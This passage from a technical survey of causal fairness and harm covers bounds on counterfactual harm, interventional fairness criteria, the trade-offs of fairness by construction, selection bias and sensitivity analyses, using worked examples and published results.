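| Rho and colleagues, COMPAS, age and sex | Yes | Possible, but not used | 0.24–0.42 (95% ranges) | 4 of 6 |
| Su and colleagues, invented data | No | Yes | 0.26–0.30 | 1 of 4 |

### Bounds on harm

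In a randomised trial of an agent's action, the only unknowns are the shares of the four types of patient. Let p0 be the survival rate without treatment and p1 the survival rate with it. The share of patients whom the treatment kills, P(Y_0 = 1, Y_1 = 0), then satisfies

max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ P(Y_0 = 1, Y_1 = 0) ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1)

Tian and Pearl state these inequalities for the share of people who benefit, and swapping the two arms of the trial gives the version for harm. Both bounds are tight. The upper bound holds because the people the treatment kills are among those who would survive without it and among those who would die with it, so they cannot outnumber either group. The lower bound holds because a treatment that reduces survival by 10 percentage points must kill at least 10% of patients.

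In the example from Richens and colleagues, p0 is 0.5 and p1 is 0.8 for both treatments. The bounds therefore put each treatment's harm between 0 and 0.2, although the true values are 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2.

The width of the interval equals the smallest of p0, 1 − p0, p1 and 1 − p1, so it is at most 0.5 and shrinks to zero as either outcome becomes certain. The interval is widest when the probability of survival is 0.5 under both treatments, as in the two-coin trial.

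Tian and Pearl also show that combining a trial with ordinary records can narrow the interval. In the invented hospital, 25% of patients would survive if everyone took the drug and 40% if no one did, so the trial alone puts the share harmed between 0.15 and 0.40. The records add two facts:

- About 23% of patients went untreated and lived, and 7.5% were treated and died. Everyone whom the drug would harm belongs to one of these groups, so the share harmed is at most about 0.30.
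- About 44% of patients survived under the doctors' actual choices, compared with 25% if everyone had taken the drug. At least 19% must therefore have survived because they did not get it.

The interval narrows to between 0.19 and 0.30, and the true share in this invented population is 0.225. Confounding makes the records useful here, because the doctors' choices carry information about which patients the drug would save.

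### How covariates narrow the bounds

A covariate is a feature recorded before treatment, such as age or the result of a blood test. An analyst can apply the inequalities separately to patients with each value of a covariate and then average the bounds. The resulting interval is never wider than the original and is often much narrower.

*Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to study whether different groups have equal access to a scarce treatment. It measures access as the share of patients who get the treatment among those who would die without it. Suppose 90 out of 100 patients would die untreated, and doctors treat 50. At most 10 of those treated did not need the treatment, so between 40 and 50 of the 90 who needed it got it. But if 30% of patients would die untreated and doctors treat 30%, the share could be anything from none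 to all. Covariates that predict both risk and treatment can narrow even this interval, because they make both close to certain for many patients.

The same approach distinguishes the two treatments in Richens and colleagues' example. Suppose a blood test divides patients into two halves. Without treatment, 90% of the stronger half and 10% of the weaker half survive. In each half, as before, Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

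| | Stronger half | Weaker half | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival without treatment | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Survival with Treatment 1 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Survival with Treatment 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Harm of Treatment 1 | 0 to 0.04 | 0 to 0.10 | 0 to 0.07 |
| Harm of Treatment 2 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.15 |

The last column averages the two halves. The overall survival rates are the same as before, but the trial now shows that Treatment 2 lowers survival in the stronger half from 90% to 80%, a drop that can't be seen in the overall rates. Treatment 2 therefore kills at least 10% of that half, or 5% of all patients, who would otherwise have lived.

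The two intervals still overlap slightly, so Treatment 1 could in theory be more harmful. They would separate if the test were a little better, with untreated survival above about 92% in the stronger half and below 8% in the weaker half. A perfect predictor of untreated survival would give a harm of exactly 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2, and neither the intervals nor these exact values require the structural equations.

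A perfect allergy test would also let researchers determine the share of patients harmed by Treatment 2. All allergic patients die if they get it, so the share harmed is the share who are allergic and would survive without treatment. Researchers could measure that share in the untreated arm of the trial.

Covariates matter even more for judging what happened to a particular patient. Suppose someone has died after Treatment 2, and the family wants to know whether they would have lived without it. The probability that they would have is the share of patients killed by the treatment divided by the share who died. Without the blood test, this could be anything from 0/0.2 to 0.2/0.2, or 0% to 100%, so the trial rules nothing out. With the test, the probability is at least 0.1/0.2, or 50%, if the patient was in the stronger half, and at most 50% if they were in the weaker half.

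### Using the upper bound in place of harm

Richens and colleagues propose that an agent that does not know the true SCM subtract λ times the upper bound on harm from expected utility, instead of λ times the harm itself. They cite work on counterfactual fairness that faced the same limitation, and they consider bounds particularly suitable for harm.

This is safe in one respect. If an action still scores at least as well as the default, its expected benefit is at least 1 + λ times its expected harm, whichever model is true. This holds because the default action does no harm by definition, so its score does not change, and every other action scores no higher than it would with the true harm. Guaranteeing that the fair bandit had a permissible policy required an extra assumption, but a harm-averse agent can always choose the default.

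The drawback of this safety is that the agent may reject harmless actions. With utility 1 for survival and 0 for death, both treatments in the example score 0.8 − 0.2λ, and no treatment scores 0.5. An agent with λ = 2 would score both treatments at 0.4 and leave everyone untreated. It would reject Treatment 1, which harms nobody and would save 30% of patients, and also Treatment 2, which would score 0.6 if the agent knew the true harm.

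The upper bound also does little to help the agent choose between treatments. Without covariates, a treatment's score is

p1 − λ × min(p0, 1 − p1)

As p1 rises, the first term increases and the penalty falls or stays the same, so the treatment with the higher survival rate gets the higher score whatever the value of λ. An agent that simply maximised survival would rank the treatments in the same order. In this setting, using the upper bound makes an agent more reluctant to treat anyone but no better at avoiding the more harmful treatment. The upper bound therefore cannot guarantee that the agent will avoid strictly harmful actions, which was the reason for introducing harm-penalised utility.

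The blood test makes the proposal much more useful. If the agent must give all patients the same treatment, Treatment 1 now scores 0.8 − 0.07λ and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.15λ, so any harm-averse agent prefers Treatment 1. An agent with λ = 2 that can treat the halves differently leaves the stronger half untreated and gives Treatment 2 to the weaker half. Overall survival is then 85%, compared with 50% for the same agent without the test and 80% for either treatment given to everyone.

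The agent is still too cautious with the stronger half, where Treatment 1 would raise survival from 90% to 96%. The trial cannot rule out that Treatment 1 kills up to 4% of these patients while saving up to 10%. Knowing how the drug works might rule this out by showing that the drug never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived.

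## Criteria that need only interventions

Counterfactual fairness and counterfactual harm both depend on a joint distribution that cannot be identified from experiments, so bounds leave many cases undecided. One way around this is to switch to an interventional criterion, which depends only on outcome distributions under interventions. Another is to keep the original criterion but use only decision rules that meet it whatever the structural equations are.

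### Interventional fairness

Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Capuchin*, ask the user to sort people's recorded attributes into two kinds. The protected attribute may legitimately influence the decision through admissible attributes, but not through inadmissible ones. For a university, department choice might be admissible and hobbies inadmissible. Let X be the protected attribute, A the admissible attributes and Ŷ the decision. The decision is interventionally fair if

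P(Ŷ = y | do(X = x), do(A = a)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(X = x′), do(A = a))

for all values of y, a, x and x′. If an experimenter gave everyone the same admissible attributes, changing everyone's protected attribute would then leave the overall distribution of decisions unchanged.

Later papers use this version. Salimi and colleagues use a stricter criterion, "justifiable fairness", which requires the equation to hold even when the experimenter also fixes any selection of the inadmissible attributes. This detects biases that cancel out. Suppose half of all applicants are qualified, half of each sex applies to each of two departments, and physics admits only qualified men while history admits only qualified women. A quarter of each sex gets in, so changing everyone's sex would not alter the overall admission rate. But if everyone had to apply to physics, half of the men and none of the women would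 get in. The version in later papers does not detect this bias unless the user has listed department as admissible.

Setting an attribute is different from comparing people who happen to share it. In another of their examples, a college admits every qualified applicant and nobody else, and half of each sex is qualified:

| Department | Share of women applying there | Share of men applying there | Women admitted | Men admitted |
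|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| B | 50% | 90% | 20% | 44% |

Both departments admit men at a higher rate because qualified and unqualified women choose different departments. The gap looks like discrimination, but if everyone had to apply to A, half of each sex would get in, and the same is true of B. An analyst can work this out from records only if they include qualifications. Without them, the analyst faces the problem Kruskal raised about Berkeley. Bhadane and colleagues' interventional hypothesis is the same equation, with department as the admissible attribute.

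Enforcing the criterion does not necessarily require a causal graph. Salimi and colleagues add and delete training records until the outcome is statistically independent of the inadmissible attributes among people with the same admissible attributes. They prove that any classifier that predicts the repaired outcomes well is justifiably fair. On census records, their most flexible algorithm removed almost half of the measured discrimination and lowered accuracy by 1%.

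They argue that strict interventional fairness is the strongest standard that can be tested from data and still detects discrimination against groups. They also show that it does not protect individuals. Their example is the reversal model of the two coins, with sex in place of treatment and college admission in place of recovery. Every applicant would have had the opposite result as a member of the other sex, yet the college meets the standard. If the hidden coin were recorded, an experimenter could fix it too, and the college would fail. The verdict therefore depends on which variables are recorded, even though the college treats every applicant as before.

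### Effects on groups and strata

Plečko and Bareinboim recommend measuring effects on the smallest groups for which they are identifiable: people with a given attribute value (the group level) or with the same values of Z, the features that the attribute does not affect (the stratum level). The total effect in a stratum is

P(Y_{x1} = 1 | Z = z) − P(Y_{x0} = 1 | Z = z)

This uses only interventions. The corresponding direct and indirect effects still involve nested outcomes, and so rely on cross-world independence.

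Averages can hide biases that appear in smaller groups. In one example, a startup favours men among younger applicants and women among older ones, with a direct effect of sex of 20 percentage points in each age group. These effects cancel out across all applicants, but the direct effect among women is 3.6 points because somewhat more of them are young than old.

For these measures, an analyst needs only a rough graph that sorts the variables into possible confounders and mediators. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the arrows within each set make no difference.

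The drawback is that disputes are often about groups defined by a mediator. Another startup in their paper discriminates against women by about 9 points on average, but replies that it mainly hires highly educated people and treats men and women in that group equally. This is true in the example, and an analyst could check it because sex does not affect education. If sex did affect education, "highly educated women" would be a group defined by a mediator, and the effect on them would not be identifiable.

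### Enforcing the criterion on a partly known graph

Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, train predictors when the data and background knowledge leave some arrows undirected. Their method estimates how the other features would be distributed under each setting of the protected attribute, and generates artificial people from these distributions. It then trains a neural network to minimise

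prediction error + λ × difference between the distributions of predictions under the two settings

The number λ sets how much accuracy to give up for fairness. The difference is identifiable if and only if no undirected edge joins a protected or admissible attribute to any other feature. Otherwise the method tries each possible direction and averages the results, so the average could be low even if the predictions are very unfair in one of the graphs.

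*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) uses the worst case instead of the average. Learning a large graph takes many statistical tests, and their errors accumulate. To need far fewer tests, the method has the user group the variables into clusters, such as medical results and physical test scores, before an algorithm works out which clusters affect which. It then lists every set of clusters that an analyst might have to adjust for, calculates unfairness with each set, and penalises the largest value. If the clusters are too coarse to find such a set, the method splits some of them and tries again.

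Both methods assume that there is no hidden confounding. Chikahara's guarantee also requires that the clusters do not affect one another in a circle.

The table gives his results on three real datasets, averaged over 20 runs. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Unfairness is the difference between the distributions of predictions under interventions. The last row shows a predictor that uses only features the protected attribute does not affect.

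| Predictor | Census: AUC | Census: unfairness | German credit: AUC | German credit: unfairness | Students: AUC | Students: unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.874 | 0.030 | 0.762 | 0.173 | 0.697 | 0.061 |
| Zuo and colleagues (2024) | 0.812 | 0.015 | 0.756 | 0.082 | 0.641 | 0.005 |
| Chikahara | 0.829 | 0.014 | 0.760 | 0.065 | 0.660 | 0.001 |
| Unaffected features only | 0.709 | 0 | 0.582 | 0 | 0.628 | 0 |

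Enforcing the interventional criterion reduced accuracy slightly on the credit data and more on the other two datasets. The evidence that it improved fairness on the census data is weak, because the unfairness of the predictor with all features had a standard deviation of 0.024 between runs, which is larger than the improvement. Chikahara also measured unfairness using causal graphs from earlier studies, and those graphs may be wrong.

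Clustering helps most when there are many variables. In simulations with 5,000 records and linear equations, the cluster method and the 2024 method were almost equally accurate. With 15 variables, the cluster method's unfairness score was 0.060 and the 2024 method's was 0.069. With 45 variables, the scores were 0.020 and 0.040.

Small datasets also make it hard to check whether a predictor is fair. Zuo and colleagues tested their method on the records of 395 students, which left 39 artificial students in the test set. They warn that the unfairness score may not be accurate.

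The main experiments in both papers had no admissible attributes, so the methods required only that the overall distribution of predictions stay the same. The college with two oppositely biased departments would meet that standard.

### Fairness by construction

The predictor in the last row of the table is both counterfactually and interventionally fair. It follows the Level 1 method of Kusner and colleagues, which produces predictors that are fair on both the individual and the average reading in every model with the same graph.

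In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) extend counterfactual fairness to cases where several causal graphs fit the data. A predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only features that the protected attribute affects in none of these graphs, provided the true graph is among them. A relaxed version also uses features that the attribute affects in some of the graphs but not in others.

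If nothing in the graph causes the protected attribute, every edge that touches the attribute points away from it. Zuo and colleagues prove that this determines which other features the attribute affects, so no doubtful features remain and the designer can do as well as someone who knows the whole graph. The assumption is reasonable for sex, since education or salary cannot cause it.

They measured the cost on simulated data from 100 random graphs of each size. The figures below are average prediction errors (root mean square).

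| Features used | Error, 10 variables | Error, 40 variables | Unfairness, 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.621 | 0.600 | 0.288 |
| Certainly or possibly unaffected | 1.031 | 0.755 | 0.023 |
| Unaffected in the true graph | 1.065 | 0.766 | 0 |
| Certainly unaffected | 1.137 | 0.800 | 0 |

Most of the extra error comes from discarding features that the attribute really does affect. Not knowing the graph adds less.

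They lost little accuracy when they predicted the mathematics grades of the same 395 students. In the graph they learned from the data, sex affected only study time, going out, weekday drinking and weekend drinking. Leaving out sex and these four features raised the error from 3.49 to 3.51. By contrast, in the credit-risk data that Zuo and colleagues used in 2024, the protected attribute was age and it affected every other feature, so only a constant predictor would be guaranteed to be fair.

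### A lottery for college places

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, show that a designer has little room to keep some of the affected features and still satisfy counterfactual fairness. Their example is a college that knows only each applicant's race and test score, where race affects the score through educational opportunities. They prove that if an applicant with any given score might have had any other score as a member of another race, a counterfactually fair policy must give every applicant the same chance of admission.

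To see why, suppose there are two races and the highest chance of admission any applicant has is 60%. Counterfactual fairness requires that an applicant with this chance would also have had a 60% chance if they had been of the other race. Their chance as a member of the other race is an average over the scores they might have had. Since no score gives a chance above 60%, the average can be 60% only if every one of those scores gives exactly 60%. Everyone of the other race therefore has a 60% chance, and the same argument applied to them shows that everyone of the first race does too.

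If the college also recorded age, and race did not affect age, a fair policy could base admission on age but would still have to ignore applicants' scores.

The proof fails if race changes everyone's score by the same constant. A college could then set admission thresholds that differ by this constant and be counterfactually fair. The Level 3 law school model and Model 1 of the salary example are of this kind. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such cases exceptional, because race probably affects different people's scores in different ways.

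The theorem also means that designers who know only the graph generally cannot do better than fairness by construction. In one of the models that fit their data, a person's scores under the two races are independent of each other. If every score occurs in both groups, the theorem applies to that model, and only a policy that ignores the scores is fair in it.

Nilforoshan and colleagues then compare policies by how many admitted students graduate and how many come from an underrepresented group. They prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, any counterfactually fair policy is worse on both measures than some other policy with the same number of places. For example, if a college has places for a quarter of its applicants, a lottery admits a quarter of each group. Admitting the top-scoring quarter of each group instead keeps the same mix of groups and produces more graduates,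 as long as scores predict graduation. The college can then give a few more places to the underrepresented group and still have more graduates than under the lottery.

This is a strong argument against counterfactual fairness for anyone who values these two outcomes. Someone who thinks each applicant has a right not to lose a place because of their race could reply that totals are the wrong measure. The better policy also conflicts with the legal doctrine of disparate treatment, because it uses a different threshold for each race.

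### Does counterfactual fairness amount to demographic parity?

Admitting the top quarter of each group satisfies demographic parity, since every group has the same admission rate. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that demographic parity can replace counterfactual fairness.

Silva replies that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity only in the simplest graphs. The implication can fail when a predictor uses features that are correlated with the protected attribute but not affected by it. For example, Plečko and Bareinboim found that race and age are correlated in the COMPAS data. A predictor based on age alone is counterfactually fair with respect to race, since race does not affect age, but its predictions are distributed differently across racial groups.

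In the simplest graphs, though, the implication gives a useful test of the causal model. Kusner and colleagues point out in an appendix that a predictor based on error terms, as in Level 3, should satisfy demographic parity if its causal model is correct. If the predictions differ in distribution between groups, the model is wrong.

The converse is false, since the predictor W + X in the salary example satisfies demographic parity but is not counterfactually fair. A weaker version is true. If the attribute affects the other features, there is no confounding, and a predictor satisfies demographic parity, then some causal model fits the data and makes the predictor counterfactually fair. This model first draws a prediction for each person. It then draws the features they would have as a woman from those of women with that prediction, and the features they would have as a man from those of men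 with that prediction. Demographic parity guarantees that both sets of features have the right distribution.

A predictor that satisfies demographic parity is fair in some model that fits the data. Silva objects that an adversary could choose another model that also fits the data but in which the predictor is unfair. He quotes Rosenblatt and Witter as acknowledging that their proof uses "a trivial causal model".

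Rosenblatt and Witter also report experiments on several datasets, in which two simple methods were fairer, more accurate and faster than three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness. Silva disputes the comparison, saying that their version of Level 1 only withholds the protected attribute, whereas the real Level 1 also leaves out every feature that the attribute affects.

Their simple methods also keep individuals in the same order within each group. If there is only one score, such a method is counterfactually fair when everyone would have had the same rank in the other group. This assumption may be reasonable, but it concerns individuals' counterfactual scores, and checking demographic parity does not test it.

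### The same options for harm

An interventional criterion for harm would compare expected outcomes, passing an action if people do at least as well on average as they would under the default action. A randomised trial can test this, but the result is the same for both treatments in Richens and colleagues' example, because each raises survival from 50% to 80%.

The criterion is more informative if it must hold in every stratum. If we stratify by the blood test from the previous section, Treatment 1 raises survival in both halves of the population, but Treatment 2 lowers it in the stronger half and so fails the criterion. As with the college's hidden coin, recording another variable changes the verdict.

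If a treatment passes the test for an outcome such as survival, the lower bound on its harm is zero. The treatment is then harmless in at least one model that fits the trial data, just as a predictor that satisfies demographic parity is fair in at least one model.

A designer can also guarantee zero harm in every causal model by always taking the default action. This corresponds to a constant predictor, which is always counterfactually fair.

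| | Fairness, in a simple graph without confounding | Harm, measured by survival in a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in at least one model that fits the data | Predictions have the same distribution in each group | Survival is at least as high as under the default |
| Passes in every model that fits the data | Predictor ignores every feature the attribute affects | Action is the default, or nobody survives under the default, or everyone survives under the action |

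The guarantee against harm is usually more restrictive. A college that cannot use any affected feature may still admit everyone, admit no one, hold a lottery or select by age. A hospital that used a lottery to choose between treatment and the default would reduce expected harm but not eliminate it.

If the default is no treatment and the hospital always chooses it, half of the patients die, compared with a fifth under either treatment. With better information, fewer would die. If a test could perfectly predict who would survive untreated, the hospital could give Treatment 2 only to the others. Everyone in that group would die without treatment, so the harm would be zero in every model, and 90% of all patients would survive.

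### Should an undetectable difference affect policy?

Without such a test, a hospital that compares expected outcomes has no reason to prefer either treatment, which some people would consider a serious failing. If Richens and colleagues' model is correct, then of every 100 patients given Treatment 2, it kills 10 who would have lived without it, while Treatment 1 kills none. The families of those ten have a complaint against the hospital that the families of patients Treatment 1 failed to save do not. Similarly, Salimi and colleagues describe decisions that depend on sex and a hidden coin as clearly unfair to individuals, although their own criterion allows such decisions.

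A difference that outcome data cannot reveal may also become detectable later. The trial cannot show whether Treatment 2 kills patients who would otherwise have lived, but a doctor who discovered the allergy could test for it. The treatments would have differed just as much before the discovery.

The opposing view draws on Dawid's criticism, as Silva reports it, that no possible experiment could falsify some of the most general implications of counterfactual assumptions. Suppose two hospitals have identical patients, treatments and trial results, but their analysts choose different equations. One hospital might then reject a treatment that the other gives to everyone, and no trial of the treatments could show which hospital was right. This makes it hard to hold either hospital accountable for its decision. A patient who cares only about surviving also has no reason to prefer either treatment,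 since both offer an 80% chance of survival.

Trying to avoid undetectable harm can also lead to more deaths. An agent with λ = 2 that penalises the upper bound on harm leaves everyone in the example untreated. The college lottery can similarly leave an underrepresented group with fewer places and fewer graduates than another policy would.

Silva shares Dawid's dislike of unnecessary counterfactuals, but notes that even Dawid accepts that some questions require them. Determining whether a drug killed a particular patient seems to require them, but it is less clear that choosing a treatment for future patients does.

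When two treatments have the same survival rate, the disagreement has little practical importance. A hospital can choose the one its doctors believe never kills anyone, and if they are wrong about how the drugs work, no more patients will die than under the other treatment. The choice is harder when the treatment that seems harmless saves fewer people. Choosing it means accepting more deaths overall, which a trial can measure, to prevent deaths that can be attributed to the other treatment only with a causal model.

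## Added assumptions and sensitivity analysis

When the data allow a range of answers, an analyst who wants a single one has to add an assumption about the structural equations. Doctors make such an assumption when they trust their own account of how a drug works. No data can fully confirm the assumption, so a careful analyst also varies it and reports how much the conclusion changes. This is called sensitivity analysis. In fairness research, most sensitivity analyses vary hidden confounding or the graph. In a randomised trial of an agent's action, only the mechanism is left to vary.

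### Assumptions that give a single answer

Researchers often rely on one of these assumptions:

- **Additive noise:** each feature equals a function of its causes plus a background term, which stays the same when the causes change.
- **Preserved ranks:** someone who outperforms 90% of their own group would also have outperformed 90% of the other group.
- **Monotonicity:** changing X in a given direction never lowers anyone's outcome. For example, being a man never costs an applicant a job.

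In the salary example, assuming either additive noise or preserved ranks is enough to choose Model 1 over Model 2. The man whose performance is 1 is 2 points above the average for men. Under additive noise, he would keep those 2 points as a woman and perform at 2. Under preserved ranks, he would outperform about 98% of women, just as he does men, which also puts his performance at 2. Model 2 violates both assumptions because sex reverses the sign of the background term. An analyst who accepts either assumption will therefore conclude that the salaries are counterfactually fair.

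The two assumptions give different answers when one group varies more than the other. If women's performance had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, preserved ranks would put the man at 4. The unequal spreads would refute additive noise, which implies the same spread in both groups. Data cannot refute preserved ranks, because matching each percentile of men with the same percentile of women always reproduces both distributions. But matching the top men with the bottom women reproduces them equally well.

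Monotonicity is useful for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a company hires 60% of men and 40% of women, and there is no confounding. If monotonicity holds, meaning that no one would be hired as a woman but rejected as a man, then exactly 20% of applicants would be hired only as men. If the two rates were equal, the same assumption would imply that no applicant would have had a different result as the other sex. In the two-coin example, monotonicity therefore excludes the reversal model and leaves the no-effect model.

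### One background factor, two answers

Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, criticise earlier neural-network methods for inferring hidden variables that the data do not identify. They set out what an analyst has to assume about a feature W that the protected attribute X affects, given other features Z that it does not affect:

1. **Consistency:** a person's recorded W is the value W would take if X were set to the person's actual attribute.
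2. **Overlap:** people with each value of Z occur in both groups.
3. **Unconfoundedness:** among people with the same Z, the potential values W_x are unrelated to X.
4. **A strictly monotone mechanism:** given X and Z, a single background factor determines W, and W either always rises or always falls as that factor increases.

Even these assumptions leave two possible counterfactuals for each person. Someone at the 98th percentile of their own group would have been at either the 98th or the 2nd percentile of the other group. In the salary example, these are Model 1 and Model 2.

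The fourth assumption excludes all cases between the two extremes, such as the earlier example of a man who owes only part of his success to a mentor. More than one factor determines his performance, and his counterfactual performance could lie anywhere between those extremes.

Ma and colleagues train ten neural networks to generate counterfactual features and penalise the predictor for the greatest unfairness found with any of the ten, which avoids choosing between the two answers. This is cautious but can discard useful information. In the salary example, a predictor that is exactly fair in both models can use how far someone's performance is from their group's average, but not whether it is above or below. Ma and colleagues point out that the two answers are close when X and Z leave little variation in W.

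On data simulated from law school records, with known true counterfactuals, their method scored up to about 30% higher than the alternatives on a measure combining accuracy and fairness. In the published version of the paper, Ma and colleagues (2026) say that no amount of data can reliably ensure counterfactual fairness without identifying assumptions. This is true except for predictors that ignore every affected feature.

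### Who gets into the dataset

If sex is unrelated to the background factors, then had the men in a dataset been women, they would on average have resembled the women in it. Statisticians call this ignorability. A randomised trial guarantees ignorability for a treatment, but Jake Fawkes, Robin Evans and Dino Sejdinovic argue in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* that fairness datasets usually violate it because of how people come to be in them.

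The law school survey includes only people who went to law school. Some of the men in it might never have applied if they had been born female, particularly if the survey had taken place in the 1950s. Fawkes and colleagues also imagine an applicant whose disability halves the time they can study. Anyone who still gets good enough grades to apply is probably exceptional, and would have been an outstanding candidate without the disability. The standard method would compare this person with an average applicant who has no disability.

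Selection can mislead an analyst who assumes preserved ranks. Suppose men and women are equally able, and everyone would have had the same rank in the other group. A company employs all the men but only the top half of the women. The median woman at the company is at the 75th percentile of all women, so as a man she would have outperformed 75% of her male colleagues. An analyst who looks only at employees would match her with the median man.

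Fawkes and colleagues say that ignorability can still hold if the dataset covers everyone, if people enter it at random, or if the effects of selection cancel exactly. They also derive a test that can reject it. The census dataset used in many fairness experiments includes everyone in the census who works and earns more than $100 a year, and women are 0.475 times as likely as men to be in it. For ignorability to hold among the people selected, each woman's chance of selection would have to be 0.475 times the chance she would have had as a man. But a woman who meets the criteria is certain to be selected, so her chance as a man would have to be 210%, which is impossible, and the test therefore rejects ignorability for this dataset.

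Selection makes sex correlate with the background factors, much as hidden confounding does, so even the average counterfactual for a whole group is unidentifiable. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that a predictor built to be fair under the usual assumptions will satisfy demographic parity within the dataset, but its fairness will have no further causal meaning.

### Fairness in several models at once

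A designer who cannot justify a single causal model can try to make a predictor fair under several. *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) explains why requiring exact fairness under all of them is too strict. Each additional model adds constraints, until only constant predictors satisfy them all. Two models can be enough to rule out every other predictor if one of them allows a person's counterfactual features to take any values, for the same reason that the college in the earlier example had to hold a lottery.

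Russell and colleagues therefore allow predictions to change by up to ε when the protected attribute changes, and require this limit to hold with probability at least 1 − δ in every model. They train the predictor to minimise

prediction error + λ × Σ_j average of max{0, |change in prediction in model j| − ε}

The sum covers all the candidate models. A change smaller than ε carries no penalty. The designer picks the smallest λ that makes the predictor fair enough.

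In the salary example with ε = 1, the predictor W + X is exactly fair in Model 1, but in Model 2 changing someone's sex changes their prediction by twice their distance from their group's average. Multiplying the predictor by 0.25 reduces the change to half that distance, which is at most 1 for about 95% of people. This scaling achieves approximate fairness in both models, but only because it makes everyone's predictions more alike.

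Russell and colleagues tested the method on the Level 2 and Level 3 law school models and found that prediction error grew as they lowered ε. For COMPAS, they used two models that disagree about whether a defendant's criminal record directly affects the score. The predictors were still clearly more accurate than a constant prediction under strict fairness settings.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper objected that the method still requires a finite list of known models. This matters because people tend to list similar models. In both law school models, the traits that raise a Black student's scores would also have raised them if the student had been white. A predictor can be fair in both and still be unfair in a model like Model 2.

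In *Beyond Bounds*, Kim, Cho and Lee (2026) choose a prior distribution over all the causal models that fit the data, instead of a short list, and report the probability that a predictor is counterfactually fair. Their method varies the mechanism itself and gives a usable number when bounds are wide, but the number depends on the prior.

Suppose an auditor of the salary example accepts an expected gap of up to 0.5 for the man with performance 1. The gap is 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between people's performance as women and as men, so ρ must be at least 0.75. If the auditor considers every ρ from −1 to 1 equally likely, the probability of fairness is 1/8. If the auditor rules out negative values, the probability is 1/4. No data could show which prior is better, but Kim and colleagues state theirs, so a reader who disagrees with it can see what to change.

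### Letting the error terms correlate

Sensitivity analysis dates back at least to the statistician Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. An analyst assumes a hidden common cause of a certain strength and calculates how much of the apparent effect would remain. The analyst then increases the strength until the effect disappears, and asks an expert whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible.

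Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, apply this idea to the law school data. In their working model, race affects GPA and LSAT scores, GPA affects LSAT scores, and the error terms of the two scores are independent. A hidden common cause, such as help from a student's family, would make the error terms correlate. The procedure is as follows:

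1. Fit the working model and calculate each student's error terms.
2. Train a predictor of first-year grades on the error terms. This predictor is counterfactually fair if the working model is true.
3. Choose a correlation p between the error terms and refit the equations with that correlation.
4. Use the refitted equations to calculate what each student's scores would have been if their race had been different.
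5. Convert these scores into error terms using the working model, as the designer would have done, and put them into the predictor.
6. Average the squared change in the predictions. This is the unfairness at correlation p.

Repeating steps 3 to 6 gives a curve that shows how unfair the predictor could be at each level of confounding. With more than two features, Kilbertus and colleagues limit the size of each correlation and use an optimisation algorithm to find the combination within that limit that makes the predictor most unfair. Setting every correlation to the maximum does not always work, because some combinations are mathematically impossible.

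In the law school data, unfairness rose quickly as p moved away from zero, increased only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and rose again near 1. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that small errors in the model caused the first rise and that numerical problems caused the one near 1. Negative correlations led to less unfairness than positive ones.

They also used a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service. The task was to predict employees' health from their satisfaction with their job, managers and organisation, without being unfair with respect to race. They allowed the error terms of all three satisfaction scores to correlate. The curve had a similar shape, rising at small budgets, levelling off and then rising slightly again.

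At every level of confounding tested in both datasets, the fair predictor had lower unfairness scores than two baselines, one using all the features, including race, and the other using all of them except race. These scores aren't directly comparable, because Kilbertus and colleagues measured different things. For the fair predictor, they measured how much its predictions changed when race changed. For the baselines, they measured how far the predictions were from the fair predictor's. A constant predictor is perfectly fair but would count as unfair by the second measure.

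The method can also find little unfairness when the equations are simple. Suppose race adds a fixed amount to each score, and each extra point of GPA adds a fixed amount to the LSAT score. Changing a student's race then changes each score by the average gap between the races, whatever the correlation between the error terms, so the predictor would be exactly fair at every value of p. Any unfairness in the experiments must come from departures from this case, such as the curved relationships that the fitted equations allowed.

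Every version of the model keeps a student's error terms fixed when race changes. The salary example has only one feature, so there is no second error term for its error term to correlate with. The method would find no unfairness for W + X however much correlation it allowed, and it would never include Model 2. Kilbertus and colleagues leave sensitivity to the structural equations for future work.

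### Confounding of the protected attribute

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, bound the direct, indirect and spurious parts of the gap between two groups when the protected attribute shares hidden causes with other variables. A defendant's birthplace, for example, may be associated with both race and the length of a prison sentence. The bounds do not require additive noise.

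The sensitivity parameter Γ limits how strongly a hidden cause is associated with the protected attribute. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. If people with the same recorded features are split evenly between two groups, Γ = 2 means that a hidden trait can be at most a third more or less common in either group than among all these people together. An expert can judge a statement like this more easily than a correlation between error terms.

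Schröder and colleagues then train a neural network to predict accurately while keeping the worst case for each part of the gap within a chosen limit. The table shows their bounds on the unfair effects, averaged over five runs, for simulated data with a hidden cause that affected the direct path.

| Predictor | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
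| Fair if there is no hidden confounding | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
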